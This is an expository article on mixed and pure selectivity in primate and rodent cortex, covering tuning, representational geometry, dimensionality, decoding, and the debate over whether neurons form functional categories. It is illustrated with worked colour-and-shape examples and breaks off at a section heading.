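# Mixed selectivity and single-variable coding in primate cortex, and what they imply for reading a brain-like AI's world model

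## What it means for a neuron or a population to encode a variable

Neurons signal mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes. Neuroscientists usually summarise a neuron's activity by its firing rate, the number of spikes it produces per second. In the loosest sense, a neuron encodes a variable when its firing rate changes with the value of that variable. In a classic example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex fire fastest when an edge at a particular angle falls on a particular part of the retina. In areas further from the senses, a single neuron's rate may depend at once on the colour of an object, the rule the animal is following and the reward it expects. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, in contrast to pure selectivity, where a neuron's rate depends on only one variable. This difference affects whether someone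 trying to read the contents of an artificial mind should look for a concept in one unit, in a pattern across many units, or in the output of a trained decoder.

Most of the evidence comes from three parts of the brain. The prefrontal cortex, at the front, supports flexible behaviour such as following a rule and then switching to another. The inferotemporal cortex, in the temporal lobe, is mainly responsible for high-level object recognition, and *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) uses it to test theories of that ability. In macaques, this region contains the face patches, six small areas in each hemisphere. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) reports that these areas have a large concentration of cells that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. The hippocampus, deeper in the temporal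 lobe, stores memories, and many of its cells also track where an animal is.

### From spikes to tuning

An experimenter first chooses task variables, the features of the situation to vary or track, such as colour, rule or expected reward. An electrode beside the neurons then records voltage changes from several cells at once. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) describes the usual next steps. Software filters the signal, detects candidate spikes and sorts them by waveform shape, so that each group presumably comes from one neuron. The researcher then smooths each spike train over a short time window and averages across trials of the same kind. Plotting the average firing rate against a task variable gives the neuron's tuning curve.

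A firing rate is measured over a time window, and a neuron that depends on one variable early in a trial may depend on another a second later. If the sorting software mistakenly combines the spikes of a neuron that prefers blue with those of a neighbour that prefers diamonds, the result looks like a single neuron that prefers both.

### Three kinds of selectivity

The definitions in use today come mostly from work on the prefrontal cortex, where Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, made the case that mixing is useful. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, set them out with a regression. Take two variables, colour C and shape S, each with the value 0 or 1, and model a neuron's firing rate r as

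r = b₀ + b₁C + b₂S + b₃(C × S).

The researcher fits the b's to the data. If only b₁ or only b₂ differs from zero, the neuron has pure selectivity. If both do and b₃ is zero, it has linear mixed selectivity, meaning that its rate is a weighted sum of the effects of the separate variables. If b₃ differs from zero, no such sum reproduces the rate, and the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. Tye and colleagues add that the product term has to improve predictions on held-out data, since any extra term will improve the fit to the data used for fitting. A neuron labeled pure may still respond weakly to the second variable if there were too few trials to detect the effect.

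A worked example makes the difference concrete. Let green and square have the value 0, and blue and diamond the value 1. Four cells respond to the four combinations as follows, in spikes per second:

| Condition | Colour cell | Shape cell | Linear mixed cell | Match cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green square | 10 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Blue square | 30 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Green diamond | 10 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
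| Blue diamond | 30 | 30 | 35 | 20 |

The linear mixed cell follows r = 5 + 10C + 20S. Changing green to blue adds 10 spikes per second whether the shape is a square or a diamond. The match cell fires only when the two values agree, so its formula, r = 20 − 20C − 20S + 40(C × S), needs the product of the two variables. For this cell, changing green to blue lowers the rate by 20 when the shape is a square and raises it by 20 when the shape is a diamond. Mixing is linear if one variable has the same effect at every value of the other, and nonlinear if the effect differs. This test works on any such table, and *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) applied it to real cells in a study of navigation decisions.

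Nonlinear mixing takes several forms, and the match cell is an unusually neat example. Many of the mixed cells in the navigation study were active mainly for a single combination of cues, at about six times their activity for the others. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* mentions the extreme case, the so-called grandmother cell, which responds to one combination of features but to none of them alone. A cell would also count as nonlinear if its rate were 10 for a stimulus that is neither blue nor a diamond, 20 for one that is only blue or only a diamond, and 40 for a blue diamond, though its preferences for blue and for diamonds never reverse.

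### What a readout can do with these cells

Suppose an animal has to report whether colour and shape match, with each coded as 0 or 1. The exclusive-or (XOR) of the two is true when their values differ, so any decoder that can detect a match can also detect the XOR by reversing its answer. In the first experiment of *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026), two macaques saw a colour, blue or green, and then a shape, square or diamond, and the XOR of the two predicted whether the trial would end in a reward.

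The simplest plausible decoder is a linear readout, which compares a weighted sum of firing rates with a threshold. A single downstream neuron could do roughly this. The readout can decode shape by putting all the weight on the shape cell and setting the threshold at 20. It can decode colour even without the colour cell, because the linear mixed cell's rate minus the shape cell's rate is 5 for blue and −5 for green.

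The readout cannot detect a match from the colour, shape and linear mixed cells, whatever weights it uses. Each cell's rates have the same total over the two matching conditions, green square and blue diamond, as over the two mismatching ones. The colour cell gives 10 + 30 = 40 and 30 + 10 = 40, the shape cell also gives 40 and 40, and the linear mixed cell gives 5 + 35 = 40 and 15 + 25 = 40. The readout's weighted totals over the two pairs of conditions must therefore be equal too. But a working readout would be above the threshold for both matching conditions and below it for both mismatching ones, which would make the matching total larger. Adding more pure or linear mixed cells would not help, because each of them also has equal totals. The match cell's rates total 40 over the matching conditions and 0 over the mismatching ones, so a readout with all its weight on that cell and a threshold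 of 10 can detect a match.

Most of the literature makes this argument geometrically. Each neuron is an axis, so the firing rates at any moment are a point in an activity space, and a linear readout with a threshold divides that space with a flat boundary. With the colour, shape and linear mixed cells as axes, the four conditions form a parallelogram with the matching conditions at opposite corners. Both diagonals have their midpoint at (20, 20, 20). No flat boundary can separate the matching corners from the mismatching ones, because the shared midpoint would have to be on both sides. Replacing the linear mixed cell with the match cell moves one diagonal off the other, so the four points form a tetrahedron and a flat boundary can separate the two pairs.

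### Mixed relative to what?

The match cell mixes colour and shape in the strongest sense. Yet an experimenter who described the same four conditions by colour and by whether the two features match would find that the cell's rate depends on the second variable alone: 20 for a match, 0 otherwise. On that description it is a pure cell, and the shape cell is the one that now looks nonlinear:

| Shape cell | Green | Blue |
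|---|---|---|
| Match | 10 | 30 |
| Mismatch | 30 | 10 |

The same neuron can be correctly described as mixed or pure, depending on which variables are used. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to praise both in an email and out loud. It is a linear mixed cell if written and spoken praise are separate variables, and a pure cell if praise is a single variable. Experiments have found neurons like the match cell. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) used a task of judging whether two numbers were the same. Some prefrontal neurons were selective only for the decision, some only for number, and others combined the two.

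The choice of variables can change how a cell is labelled, and it can also mislead experimenters about what the cell encodes. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety whose ripe apples tend to be red. A cell that responds to red would appear to encode ripeness, and only an experiment with ripe green apples would expose the mistake. This is why definitions of mixed selectivity require variables that vary independently.

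Pohl and colleagues also distinguish two properties that are often confused when people say a neuron "encodes" a feature. A response is sensitive to a feature if the feature can be inferred from the response, and specific to it if the feature explains most of the variation in the response. Both are ratios of information, which we can calculate for the table above if the four conditions are equally likely and there is no noise. The linear mixed cell has four distinct rates, which amount to two bits, or two yes-or-no answers, and colour is one of those bits. The cell's sensitivity to colour is therefore 1, the maximum, but its specificity to colour is only one half. Only colour and shape together explain all the variation in its response. The match cell scores 0 on both measures for colour, since a rate of 20 is as likely with blue as with green, and the same is true for shape. Someone who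 tested that cell for each feature separately would wrongly conclude that it was unrelated to both.

### Mixed cells with clean directions

A change of names leaves the points in activity space exactly where they were. One can also do the reverse, and keep the arrangement of the points while changing what every neuron responds to. Start with the colour cell and the shape cell alone. Their four points are the corners of a square with sides of 20, and the sides run parallel to the two axes. Now rotate the square about its centre by about 37 degrees. Two new cells, P and Q, whose rates are the coordinates of the rotated corners, respond like this:

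| Condition | Cell P | Cell Q | 0.8P − 0.6Q | 0.6P + 0.8Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green square | 6 | 18 | −6 | 18 |
| Blue square | 22 | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| Green diamond | 18 | 34 | −6 | 38 |
| Blue diamond | 34 | 22 | 14 | 38 |

Neither P nor Q is pure, because both change with colour and with shape. But changing from green to blue raises P by 16 and lowers Q by 12 for both squares and diamonds, so colour has its own direction in activity space. Shape also has its own direction, at right angles to the colour direction. The last two columns are readouts along these directions, and each depends on only one variable.

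Each of these directions is a simple case of a subspace, which is a set of directions in activity space, any of which may involve many neurons. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, give the example of a population that mixes colour with shape or location. Its colour subspace is the part of activity space that the directions for red, green and blue span. The original pair of cells had an axis-aligned code, in which each variable has its own neuron or neurons. Cells P and Q do not have such a code, but their population keeps an abstract geometry, in which a variable has the same direction whatever the values of the other variables. Bayones and colleagues therefore warn against inferring separate kinds of neuron from separate directions in a population.

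*Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) gives the general result that the tuning curves of all the neurons determine the geometry, meaning the distances between every pair of activity patterns. The geometry does not determine the tuning curves, because a rotation changes them but preserves every distance. The rotated population supports exactly the same readouts as the original if the trial-to-trial noise is equally large in all directions. If the noise is larger for some neurons than for others, rotating the average responses can make a variable easier or harder to decode.

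### Three questions and where they come from

The example separates three questions about a population of neurons that should each get their own answer, though discussions of neural coding often give them a single one.

One of the three questions is what a single neuron responds to. The colour and shape cells differ from cells P and Q in this respect, even though the two pairs form identical squares. Classical neurophysiology studied this question by recording neurons one at a time and describing each by its tuning curve. This question is the most direct of the three and the most vulnerable to errors in sorting spikes. Bayones and colleagues note that researchers can often recover much the same population activity without assigning the spikes to single neurons.

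One approach to encoding is to study how a population's activity patterns are arranged. Ebitz and Hayden trace this approach to Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that assemblies of cells were the basic unit of computation, and to Apostolos Georgopoulos's work in the 1980s on how populations of neurons jointly signal movement. Recordings of hundreds or thousands of neurons at once have since made it routine. Related work on the distances between activity patterns grew up largely around functional brain imaging, and Kriegeskorte and Wei observe that this work and the study of tuning developed in disconnected literatures. That may be partly why claims about neurons are so often mistaken for claims about geometry, and vice versa.

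Decoding tests what a downstream neuron could recover if it had access to the whole population. The linear readout descends from Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning machine. According to Tye and colleagues, the original perceptron had a layer of randomly connected units between input and output, whose mixed responses made otherwise impossible classifications possible. Replacing the colour and shape cells with P and Q leaves the decodable variables unchanged, while adding the match cell makes a new one decodable. A successful decoder shows only that the information is present. Experimenters can decode how much an animal values an option from activity in many brain regions, but Ebitz and Hayden point out that the signal may be a by-product of the computations that produce a choice. Finding out whether the brain uses a signal requires an intervention. Pohl and colleagues cite a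 case in which stimulating neurons that prefer one direction of motion biased reports of what was seen towards that direction.

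## How nonlinear mixing lets simple readouts solve many tasks

Detecting a match is only one way to sort four conditions into two groups. A readout can answer yes or no to each condition, so c conditions allow 2^c two-way classifications, which is 16 when c is 4. Pure and linear mixed cells are enough for 14 of the 16, all except the match and its reverse, the XOR. That share falls sharply as variables are added. The table gives the counts when every variable has two values and there is no noise.

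| Variables | Conditions | Possible classifications | Possible with pure and linear mixed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 94,572 |

With five variables, a linear readout of such cells can perform about one in 45,000 of the possible classifications.

### Why mixing adds dimensions

The dimensionality of a set of activity patterns is the smallest number of coordinates that can specify all of them. In the colour and shape example, every pure or linear mixed cell has a rate built from three ingredients: a constant, C and S. The match cell lifts the patterns off their plane because it adds a fourth, the product C × S. Three two-valued variables have eight ingredients, namely the constant, the three variables, their three pairwise products and the product of all three. (Counts of dimensionality in this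 literature usually include the constant, because the readout can adjust its threshold as well as its weights. On that count the flat square has three dimensions and the tetrahedron four.)

When the activity patterns for c conditions span c dimensions, the maximum, a linear readout can make every yes/no classification of those conditions. Requiring the readout's weighted sum minus its threshold to be +1 for each "yes" condition and −1 for each "no" gives c equations in the weights and the threshold. If the c patterns are linearly independent, these equations have a solution whichever conditions get a "yes". The patterns of pure and linear mixed cells are not independent, because the two matching patterns always add up to the same total as the two mismatching ones.

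In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) calculate the maximum dimensionality of pure cells' responses. Each variable with k values contributes at most k − 1 dimensions, so two variables give at most 2k − 1, including one for the constant, while there are k² conditions. With ten values each, that is 19 dimensions for 100 conditions. For n variables, the maximum is n(k − 1) + 1 dimensions for kⁿ conditions.

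Reaching the maximum dimensionality requires nonlinear mixing, but the cells must also differ from one another. A hundred copies of the match cell add only one dimension, the same as a single copy. The cells can still have simple responses, since a population with one neuron for each condition, silent for all the others, also reaches the maximum.

A simple firing threshold is enough for a neuron to produce such a mixture. A cell that receives one unit of input for blue and one for diamonds, and fires only when its total input exceeds one unit, responds only to blue diamonds. Random wiring gives a network many different cells of this kind. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated 1,000 neurons with fixed random connections and found a nonlinear interaction between two task variables in 99.9% of them.

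### Measuring dimensionality in noisy neurons

Counting coordinates directly does not work on real recordings because experimenters average over a limited number of trials, and the leftover noise pushes the corners of a flat square slightly off their plane. The count then always comes out at the maximum. Rigotti and colleagues, in the 2013 study that brought mixed selectivity to wide attention, instead trained linear readouts on some trials, tested them on others, and estimated how many of the 2^c classifications the readouts could perform. They took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. This measure is exact at the maximum and rough below it. For example, the flat square allows 14 classifications, which gives log₂ 14, or about 3.8, rather than 3.

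Shattering dimensionality is, despite its name, the average accuracy of linear readouts over all the ways of splitting the conditions into two groups. Accuracy is measured on trials the readouts were not trained on, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as the maximum. Researchers often use only splits into equal halves. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, for instance, averages over the 35 equal splits of eight conditions. The colour and shape cells alone give perfect decoding of colour and of shape but roughly chance decoding of the match, so their shattering dimensionality is about 0.83. Adding the match cell raises it to 1. A population that does moderately well on every split can have the same average as one that is perfect on most splits and at chance on a few. The 2013 count distinguishes these two populations, but it depends on how accurate a readout must be for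 a classification to count as possible.

### The 2013 study

Rigotti and colleagues reanalysed recordings that Melissa Warden and Earl Miller had made for an earlier study of memory. A monkey held a bar and looked at the centre of a screen. Two different objects appeared one after the other, each followed by a delay. In recognition blocks, the monkey then saw another sequence and released the bar if it matched the first. In recall blocks, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it had seen earlier, in their original order. There were four possible first objects, three remaining choices for the second, and two tasks, which makes 24 conditions. The recordings covered 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys.

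Many of these neurons were nonlinear mixed cells. One responded mainly when object A or D came second, but only in recall blocks and only after object C. The researchers tested whether such cells could convey a variable that none of them signalled on average. For each variable in turn, they added noise to every neuron until its average response no longer differed between the values of that variable, while keeping the differences between individual conditions. They could still decode the variable from the population. Accuracy for task type began at chance and rose towards that of the intact population as the monkey saw more objects. Decoding also improved as the researchers included more neurons.

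The shape cell and the match cell show how this can happen. Neither cell's average firing rate differs between green and blue. But a matching square must be green and a matching diamond must be blue, so the two cells together determine the colour. A single linear readout of these two cells can classify at most three of the four conditions correctly. This ceiling rises with the number of conditions and can reach 23 out of 24.

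The second result was that the estimated dimensionality reached eight during the delay after the first object, when there were eight conditions, and the maximum of 24 during the delay after the second object. With 24 dimensions, a linear readout could in principle perform any of the 16.8 million two-way classifications of the conditions. Simulated pure cells with the same noise gave fewer than eight dimensions, close to the theoretical limit of 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 for such cells in this task. The researchers found that most neurons responded to many conditions and that the most selective ones contributed little, so the high dimensionality did not come from neurons that each responded to a single condition.

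The third result linked dimensionality to behaviour. Only the recall task had enough errors to analyse, with 12 conditions and 121 neurons with sufficient data. The dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Yet decoders trained on correct trials identified both objects just as well on error trials, so the monkeys apparently still remembered the objects when they chose wrongly. The gap in dimensionality between correct and error trials remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of every neuron's response, but nearly vanished when they subtracted the nonlinear part instead. Differences in firing rate, trial-to-trial variability and number of trials did not explain the drop.

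### How much weight the result can bear

The researchers combined neural responses from separate recording sessions as if the neurons had been recorded simultaneously, which discards any fluctuations that neurons share on a given trial. Shared fluctuations can make two conditions harder or easier to tell apart, but the researchers' checks suggested that leaving them out did not appreciably change decoding accuracy.

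The resampling matters more for the figure of 24. To estimate what populations of more than 237 neurons could do, the researchers made new neurons by relabelling the objects. For example, a recorded neuron's responses to objects A, B, C and D could become another neuron's responses to B, D, A and C. This assumes that the cortex has no systematic preference among the objects or their combinations. The researchers verified that the procedure did not create artificial dimensions, but a larger real population could still be less varied than a relabelled one. The contrast with pure cells is much more reliable than the exact value, because the numbers of classifications differ by several orders of magnitude.

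The monkeys were also highly trained, and the geometry of prefrontal activity changes with learning, so the result describes experts at one pair of tasks. A readout could learn the 16.8 million classifications from their neurons, but the monkeys never had to perform them.

The link between lower dimensionality and errors is a correlation. A lapse of attention might cause both. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that uncontrolled influences disrupt the nonlinear component, which is more fragile than the linear one. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar pattern in mice, comparing trials with identical cues on which the mice turned correctly or incorrectly. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each cell carried on average 86% less information about the XOR of the two cues on error trials. The mice completed those trials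 with normal timing, which is evidence against simple disengagement. Agreement between two species and two tasks makes a connection to behaviour more likely, though neither study changed the neurons' mixing to test whether behaviour would change too.

### The price in generalization

When a population's activity has maximal dimensionality, a readout can learn any classification of the conditions, but what it learns from some conditions may generalize poorly to others. Suppose we train a readout to tell blue from green using only squares, in a population with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape. Training puts weight on the blue-square and green-square neurons but doesn't change the weights on the two diamond neurons, so the readout is at chance on diamonds. A readout trained on the colour cell and the shape cell would classify the diamonds correctly, because switching from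 green to blue changes the activity in the same way for both shapes. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) describes a range of codes. Random patterns allow many discriminations but generalize poorly. A one-dimensional code that keeps only the answer to a single task generalizes well but is useless for other tasks. Disentangled codes are in between, since they keep several variables available and still generalize.

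Generalizing to new combinations is different from generalizing to noisy repeats of the same condition. Fusi and colleagues illustrate the problem of noise with two neurons, one responding to sounds at the left ear and the other to sounds at the right. The task is to say which sound is louder. A readout trained on only a few examples can fit them with a boundary that misclassifies many later sounds. If the readout uses only the difference between the two firing rates, the same examples are enough to place the boundary well. Reducing dimensionality helps here because it removes variation that is irrelevant to the answer.

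In 2013, Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi analysed this trade-off in a model whose neurons mix their inputs through random connections, and found that it depended on sparseness, the fraction of inputs to which a neuron responds. For example, suppose that two similar inputs drive randomly connected neurons with a correlation of 0.5, and that each neuron is either on or off. If the threshold lets each neuron respond to half of all inputs, the correlation between the two output patterns is one third. Raising the threshold so that each neuron responds to only a tenth of inputs lowers the correlation to about one quarter. Making the output patterns less alike helps when the inputs call for different responses, but hurts when they are noisy versions of the same thing.

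Barak and colleagues found that the best fraction was close to 0.1 in all the realistic situations they examined, but that figure does not hold for every kind of task. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* analysed a similar expansion in the cerebellum, where a very large number of small neurons called granule cells recode the input. For tasks such as smooth motor control, where the output must vary continuously with the input, the best code was substantially denser than classical theories predict.

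### Mixing for reliability

The arguments so far assume that a simple readout has to solve a complicated task. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, give a reason for mixing that does not depend on the readout being linear. A decoder confuses two stimuli when neural noise moves the response to one closer to the other's usual response than to its own. A good code therefore keeps the responses to different stimuli far apart for a given number of spikes.

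They compare codes for stimuli with K features, each of which has n possible values. In a code of order O, every neuron responds to one particular combination of O feature values. Order 1 is pure selectivity and order K gives each stimulus its own neuron. Take colour and shape again, with two values each. The pure code has four neurons, for green, blue, square and diamond, and two of them are active for any stimulus. Changing the colour switches one neuron off and another on, so the squared distance between the patterns is 2. The mixed code also has four neurons, one for each combination, but only one is active at a time. Changing the colour again switches one off and another on, and the squared distance is again 2. The mixed code achieves the same separation with half the energy, which the authors measure as the sum of squared firing rates. In general the squared minimum distance per unit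 of energy is 2O/K, so it always rises with the order. What rises too is the number of neurons. With six features of ten values each, the formulas give these figures:

| Features combined by each neuron | Neurons needed | Squared distance per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 2 |

In simulations at equal energy, pure codes made several orders of magnitude more errors than the best mixed code. The advantage shrinks when the energy needed to keep neurons alive is also counted, and the best code then often combines more than one feature but fewer than all. Johnston and colleagues also found that pure and lightly mixed codes do better when the size of the error matters and energy is scarce. A code with one neuron per stimulus makes few errors, but they are random, so it is as likely to mistake an angle of 90 degrees for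 180 as for 100. Giving each neuron a wider range of preferred values reduces the problem, since errors then tend to fall on similar stimuli.

All these benefits come from the distances between patterns, so they survive a rotation like the one that produced cells P and Q, provided the noise is independent and equal across neurons. The reliability argument therefore favours a high-dimensional arrangement of patterns but does not predict what any single neuron will look like.

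Johnston and colleagues looked for evidence in the lateral intraparietal area, a region of the parietal cortex involved in decisions and eye movements. Monkeys had to remember the category of a moving pattern, and on some trials they also made an eye movement unrelated to the category. The task never required a readout to combine the two, yet 31 of 61 neurons had some nonlinear mixed tuning. Forty had some pure tuning, and many had both. This fits a code designed for reliability, but it fits equally well with mixing as a by-product of random wiring, which produces interactions whether or not they are useful, as the simulated network shows. A study of bats that Johnston and colleagues discuss gives stronger evidence for reliability. The neurons that signal the direction of a bat's head shifted towards mixed coding during rapid manoeuvres, when there is little time to average out noise, and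 towards pure coding on long, steady flights. According to the study's calculations, this shift was the best strategy for a population of that size.

### Why the brain cannot mix everything

Tye and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the original theory, bring these arguments together in a 2024 review. They regard pure selectivity as the exception in the cortex, found mostly where sensory signals enter and motor commands leave. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute reports a similar balance from recordings across the mouse brain, where some neurons are specialists but most are generalists. Tye and colleagues also acknowledge that pure cells have advantages. Signals that must arrive quickly and unaltered, such as those from the eye's photoreceptors, suffer less interference when dedicated neurons carry them. Pure and linear mixed populations can have the same geometry, but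 pure cells need less energy to produce it because firing rates cannot be negative.

With V two-valued variables there are 2^V conditions, and reaching the maximum dimensionality takes about as many neurons. Laboratory tasks rarely involve more than a handful of variables, so the prefrontal cortex can mix them all. Mixing twenty variables would take about a million neurons, and mixing forty would take about a trillion, which is more than any brain has. But if twenty variables are split evenly between two tasks, and the brain never has to combine variables from different tasks, 2,048 neurons are enough.

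Something must then select which variables to mix at any moment. Carefully arranged connections could do it, but Tye and colleagues think such wiring may be hard to learn. They hypothesize two faster mechanisms: rhythmic electrical activity that synchronizes particular groups of neurons, and chemical signals such as neuromodulators, which affect neurons differently depending on their receptors. If they are right, the maximal dimensionality found in 2013 reflects a small task that monkeys had mastered, and the same neurons would mix other variables in other situations. Knowing what a prefrontal neuron responds to in one task would then not help much in predicting what it responds to in the next.

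## Whether neurons within an area fall into specialized groups

Mixed neurons can still fall into distinct groups by response profile, in which case the population is called categorical. Suppose that every neuron in an area responds to both colour and shape, half of them exactly like cell P and half exactly like cell Q. Someone who had worked out what P and Q do would understand the whole area. In a category-free population, each neuron has its own blend of the variables, so studying a hundred of them gives little help in understanding the next.

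A population of neurons can fall into categories even if none of its neurons is pure. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (Onken, Xie and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with economic value. The value of an offer of juice rises with its amount and probability and falls with the delay before it arrives, and these effects multiply. A neuron whose rate follows value therefore has nonlinear mixed selectivity for amount, probability and delay. An area could consist entirely of such neurons and still have one group for the value of apple juice and another for the value of grape juice.

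The difference is easiest to see in a plot with one point per neuron, whose coordinates are the changes in its firing rate from green to blue and from square to diamond. The colour cell is at (20, 0), the shape cell at (0, 20), P at (16, 12) and Q at (−12, 16), all on a circle of radius 20. Fifty copies each of the colour and shape cells make two spots on the axes, and fifty copies each of P and Q make two spots off the axes. A hundred neurons that don't fall into types might spread evenly around the circle. But all three populations arrange the four conditions in squares of the same size in activity space, so if the noise is equal in every neuron, decoding cannot show whether an area has types of neuron.

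### How researchers test for groups

The test begins by regressing each neuron's activity on as many variables as the task allows. The fitted coefficients are the neuron's coordinates in a space with one axis per variable. Some researchers instead use the neuron's average firing rate in each condition as its coordinates, which avoids choosing the variables in advance.

An algorithm, usually k-means, then looks for groups among the points. K-means places k centres, assigns each neuron to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. A silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. If a neuron's average distance to its own group is a, and its average distance to the nearest other group is b, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. A neuron at distance 2 from its own group and 8 from the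 next scores 0.75, while one at distances 5 and 6 scores about 0.17.

k-means always returns groups, even from a cloud that has none. It will cut a long, thin cloud into segments, and the segments can score well. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, therefore added a comparison. They generated the same number of artificial neurons from a single Gaussian cloud, which has no groups by design, and gave it the same average and the same stretch in every direction as the real one. They clustered the artificial neurons in the same way, repeated this many times, and called a population categorical only if its silhouette score was well above the artificial ones.

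An older test, called PAIRS, does not require sorting neurons into groups. It measures whether each neuron's nearest neighbours in the space point in directions closer to its own than they would in a random cloud. The index is 0 if the typical angle between neighbours is the same as in the random cloud, and 1 if neighbours point in exactly the same direction.

### The orbitofrontal dispute

The orbitofrontal cortex lies on the underside of the frontal lobe, just above the eyes, and contributes to choices between goods. Current models of how its circuits make those choices assume that different groups of cells carry different quantities, so the absence of such groups would undermine those models.

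Onken and colleagues analysed 1,008 neurons from two macaques that chose between two juices offered in varying amounts. They described each neuron by its average firing rate in nine or ten trial types, each a combination of offers and choice. They clustered the neurons by these rates alone, then grouped them again around subsets of ten candidate variables to find the subset that best reproduced the first clusters. The best set of four was the value of juice A on offer, the value of juice B on offer, the identity of the chosen juice and its value. Earlier regressions had identified the same four. The best match overall used only two variables, the values of A and B when chosen, so the number of groups is uncertain. The PAIRS index was 0.67, meaning that the typical angle between neighbouring response vectors was a third of what it would be if the vectors were randomly distributed.

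The weak point is the researchers' choice of comparisons. Their random clouds for PAIRS were round, and so was the artificial category-free population on which they validated the clustering. Their shuffled control scrambled the neurons separately for each trial type, which also destroys any stretch in the cloud. But real neurons respond similarly to similar trials. For example, a neuron that fires fast for three squares of juice B will probably fire fast for four. Even a category-free population would therefore form a stretched cloud, with closer neighbours than a round one. The results are strong evidence that these neurons are not tuned at random, but weaker evidence that they form separate groups.

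Tommy Blanchard, Steven Piantadosi and Benjamin Hayden reached the opposite conclusion about macaques in 2018. Their monkeys chose between two gambles with varying stakes. One gamble was informative, meaning the monkey learned the outcome soon after choosing it. With the other, the monkey learned the outcome only at the end of the trial. The researchers regressed each neuron's firing rate on the stakes and on informativeness. The coefficients did not concentrate along the two axes, as they would if each neuron followed one variable, and the researchers concluded that the population was category-free.

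Onken and colleagues reply that the neurons may have had groups that these two variables could not reveal. Colours marked the two kinds of gamble, so some cells might have followed the value of the informative offer and others the value of the uninformative one. Groups that are separate in the full high-dimensional space can overlap when neurons are compared on only two variables. The objection is sound in principle, but Onken and colleagues do not show that it is true of the gamble data. They also question an earlier argument for categories, which relied on a dip in the distribution of how much better one variable explained each neuron than another. Using simulated data, they show that the dip can appear when the two variables do not define separate groups, and can be missing when separate groups exist.

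The best evidence that neurons fall into categories comes from rats. Junya Hirokawa, Adam Kepecs and colleagues reported in 2019 that neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex fell into nine groups. They described each neuron by its responses in 42 conditions, reduced these to 21 dimensions, and chose the number of groups that was most stable when they resampled the data. They compared the data with a cloud of points spread by the same amount in each direction, a method that Posani and colleagues later adapted. Hirokawa and colleagues also found that neurons projecting to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, mostly carried a single quantity, the overall value of the choice. This is independent support for categories, because the researchers identified these neurons by their connections before looking at their responses.

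Two other studies make the dispute less important. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded from macaques weighing costs against benefits and found separate directions in the population's activity for value and for choice. A downstream area could read such directions whether or not the neurons fall into specialized groups. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex is Agnostic*, re-examined their earlier finding in mice that different layers of the orbitofrontal cortex represent decision variables differently. Their original analysis assumed that each neuron encoded one variable. They repeated it with a form of regression that allows several variables per neuron, and the organization by layer did not depend on that assumption.

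### The parietal cortex

The posterior parietal cortex, near the top and back of the head, combines information from the senses with plans for movement. In 2014, David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland introduced the PAIRS test to study this area in rats that judged whether a stream of clicks, flashes or both was fast or slow. The neurons' responses depended on both the rat's choice and the sense that supplied the evidence, in all proportions, and neurons with the most similar responses were no more alike than chance would predict. Onken and colleagues ran the same test on the orbitofrontal cortex and found that the most similar neurons were more alike than chance would predict. They infer that the two regions really differ, but this is less secure because the studies used different species and tasks and the test uses a round comparison cloud.

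In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Churchland suggests that one reason neurons may not fall into specialized groups is that a brain is easier to build if growing nerve fibres do not have to find precise targets.

An area can also mix some variables and organize others. Carey Zhang, Richard Andersen and colleagues reported this in 2017, using electrodes in the parietal cortex of a paralysed person who attempted or imagined movements of the hand or shoulder on either side of the body. Single neurons mixed hand and shoulder, but the representations of the two body parts were largely separate across the population. The side of the body and whether the movement was attempted or imagined were not mixed freely, because their coding depended on the body part. The researchers called this partially mixed selectivity. The same neurons may therefore be "categorical"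 for one pair of variables and "category-free" for another.

### Forty-three regions of the mouse cortex

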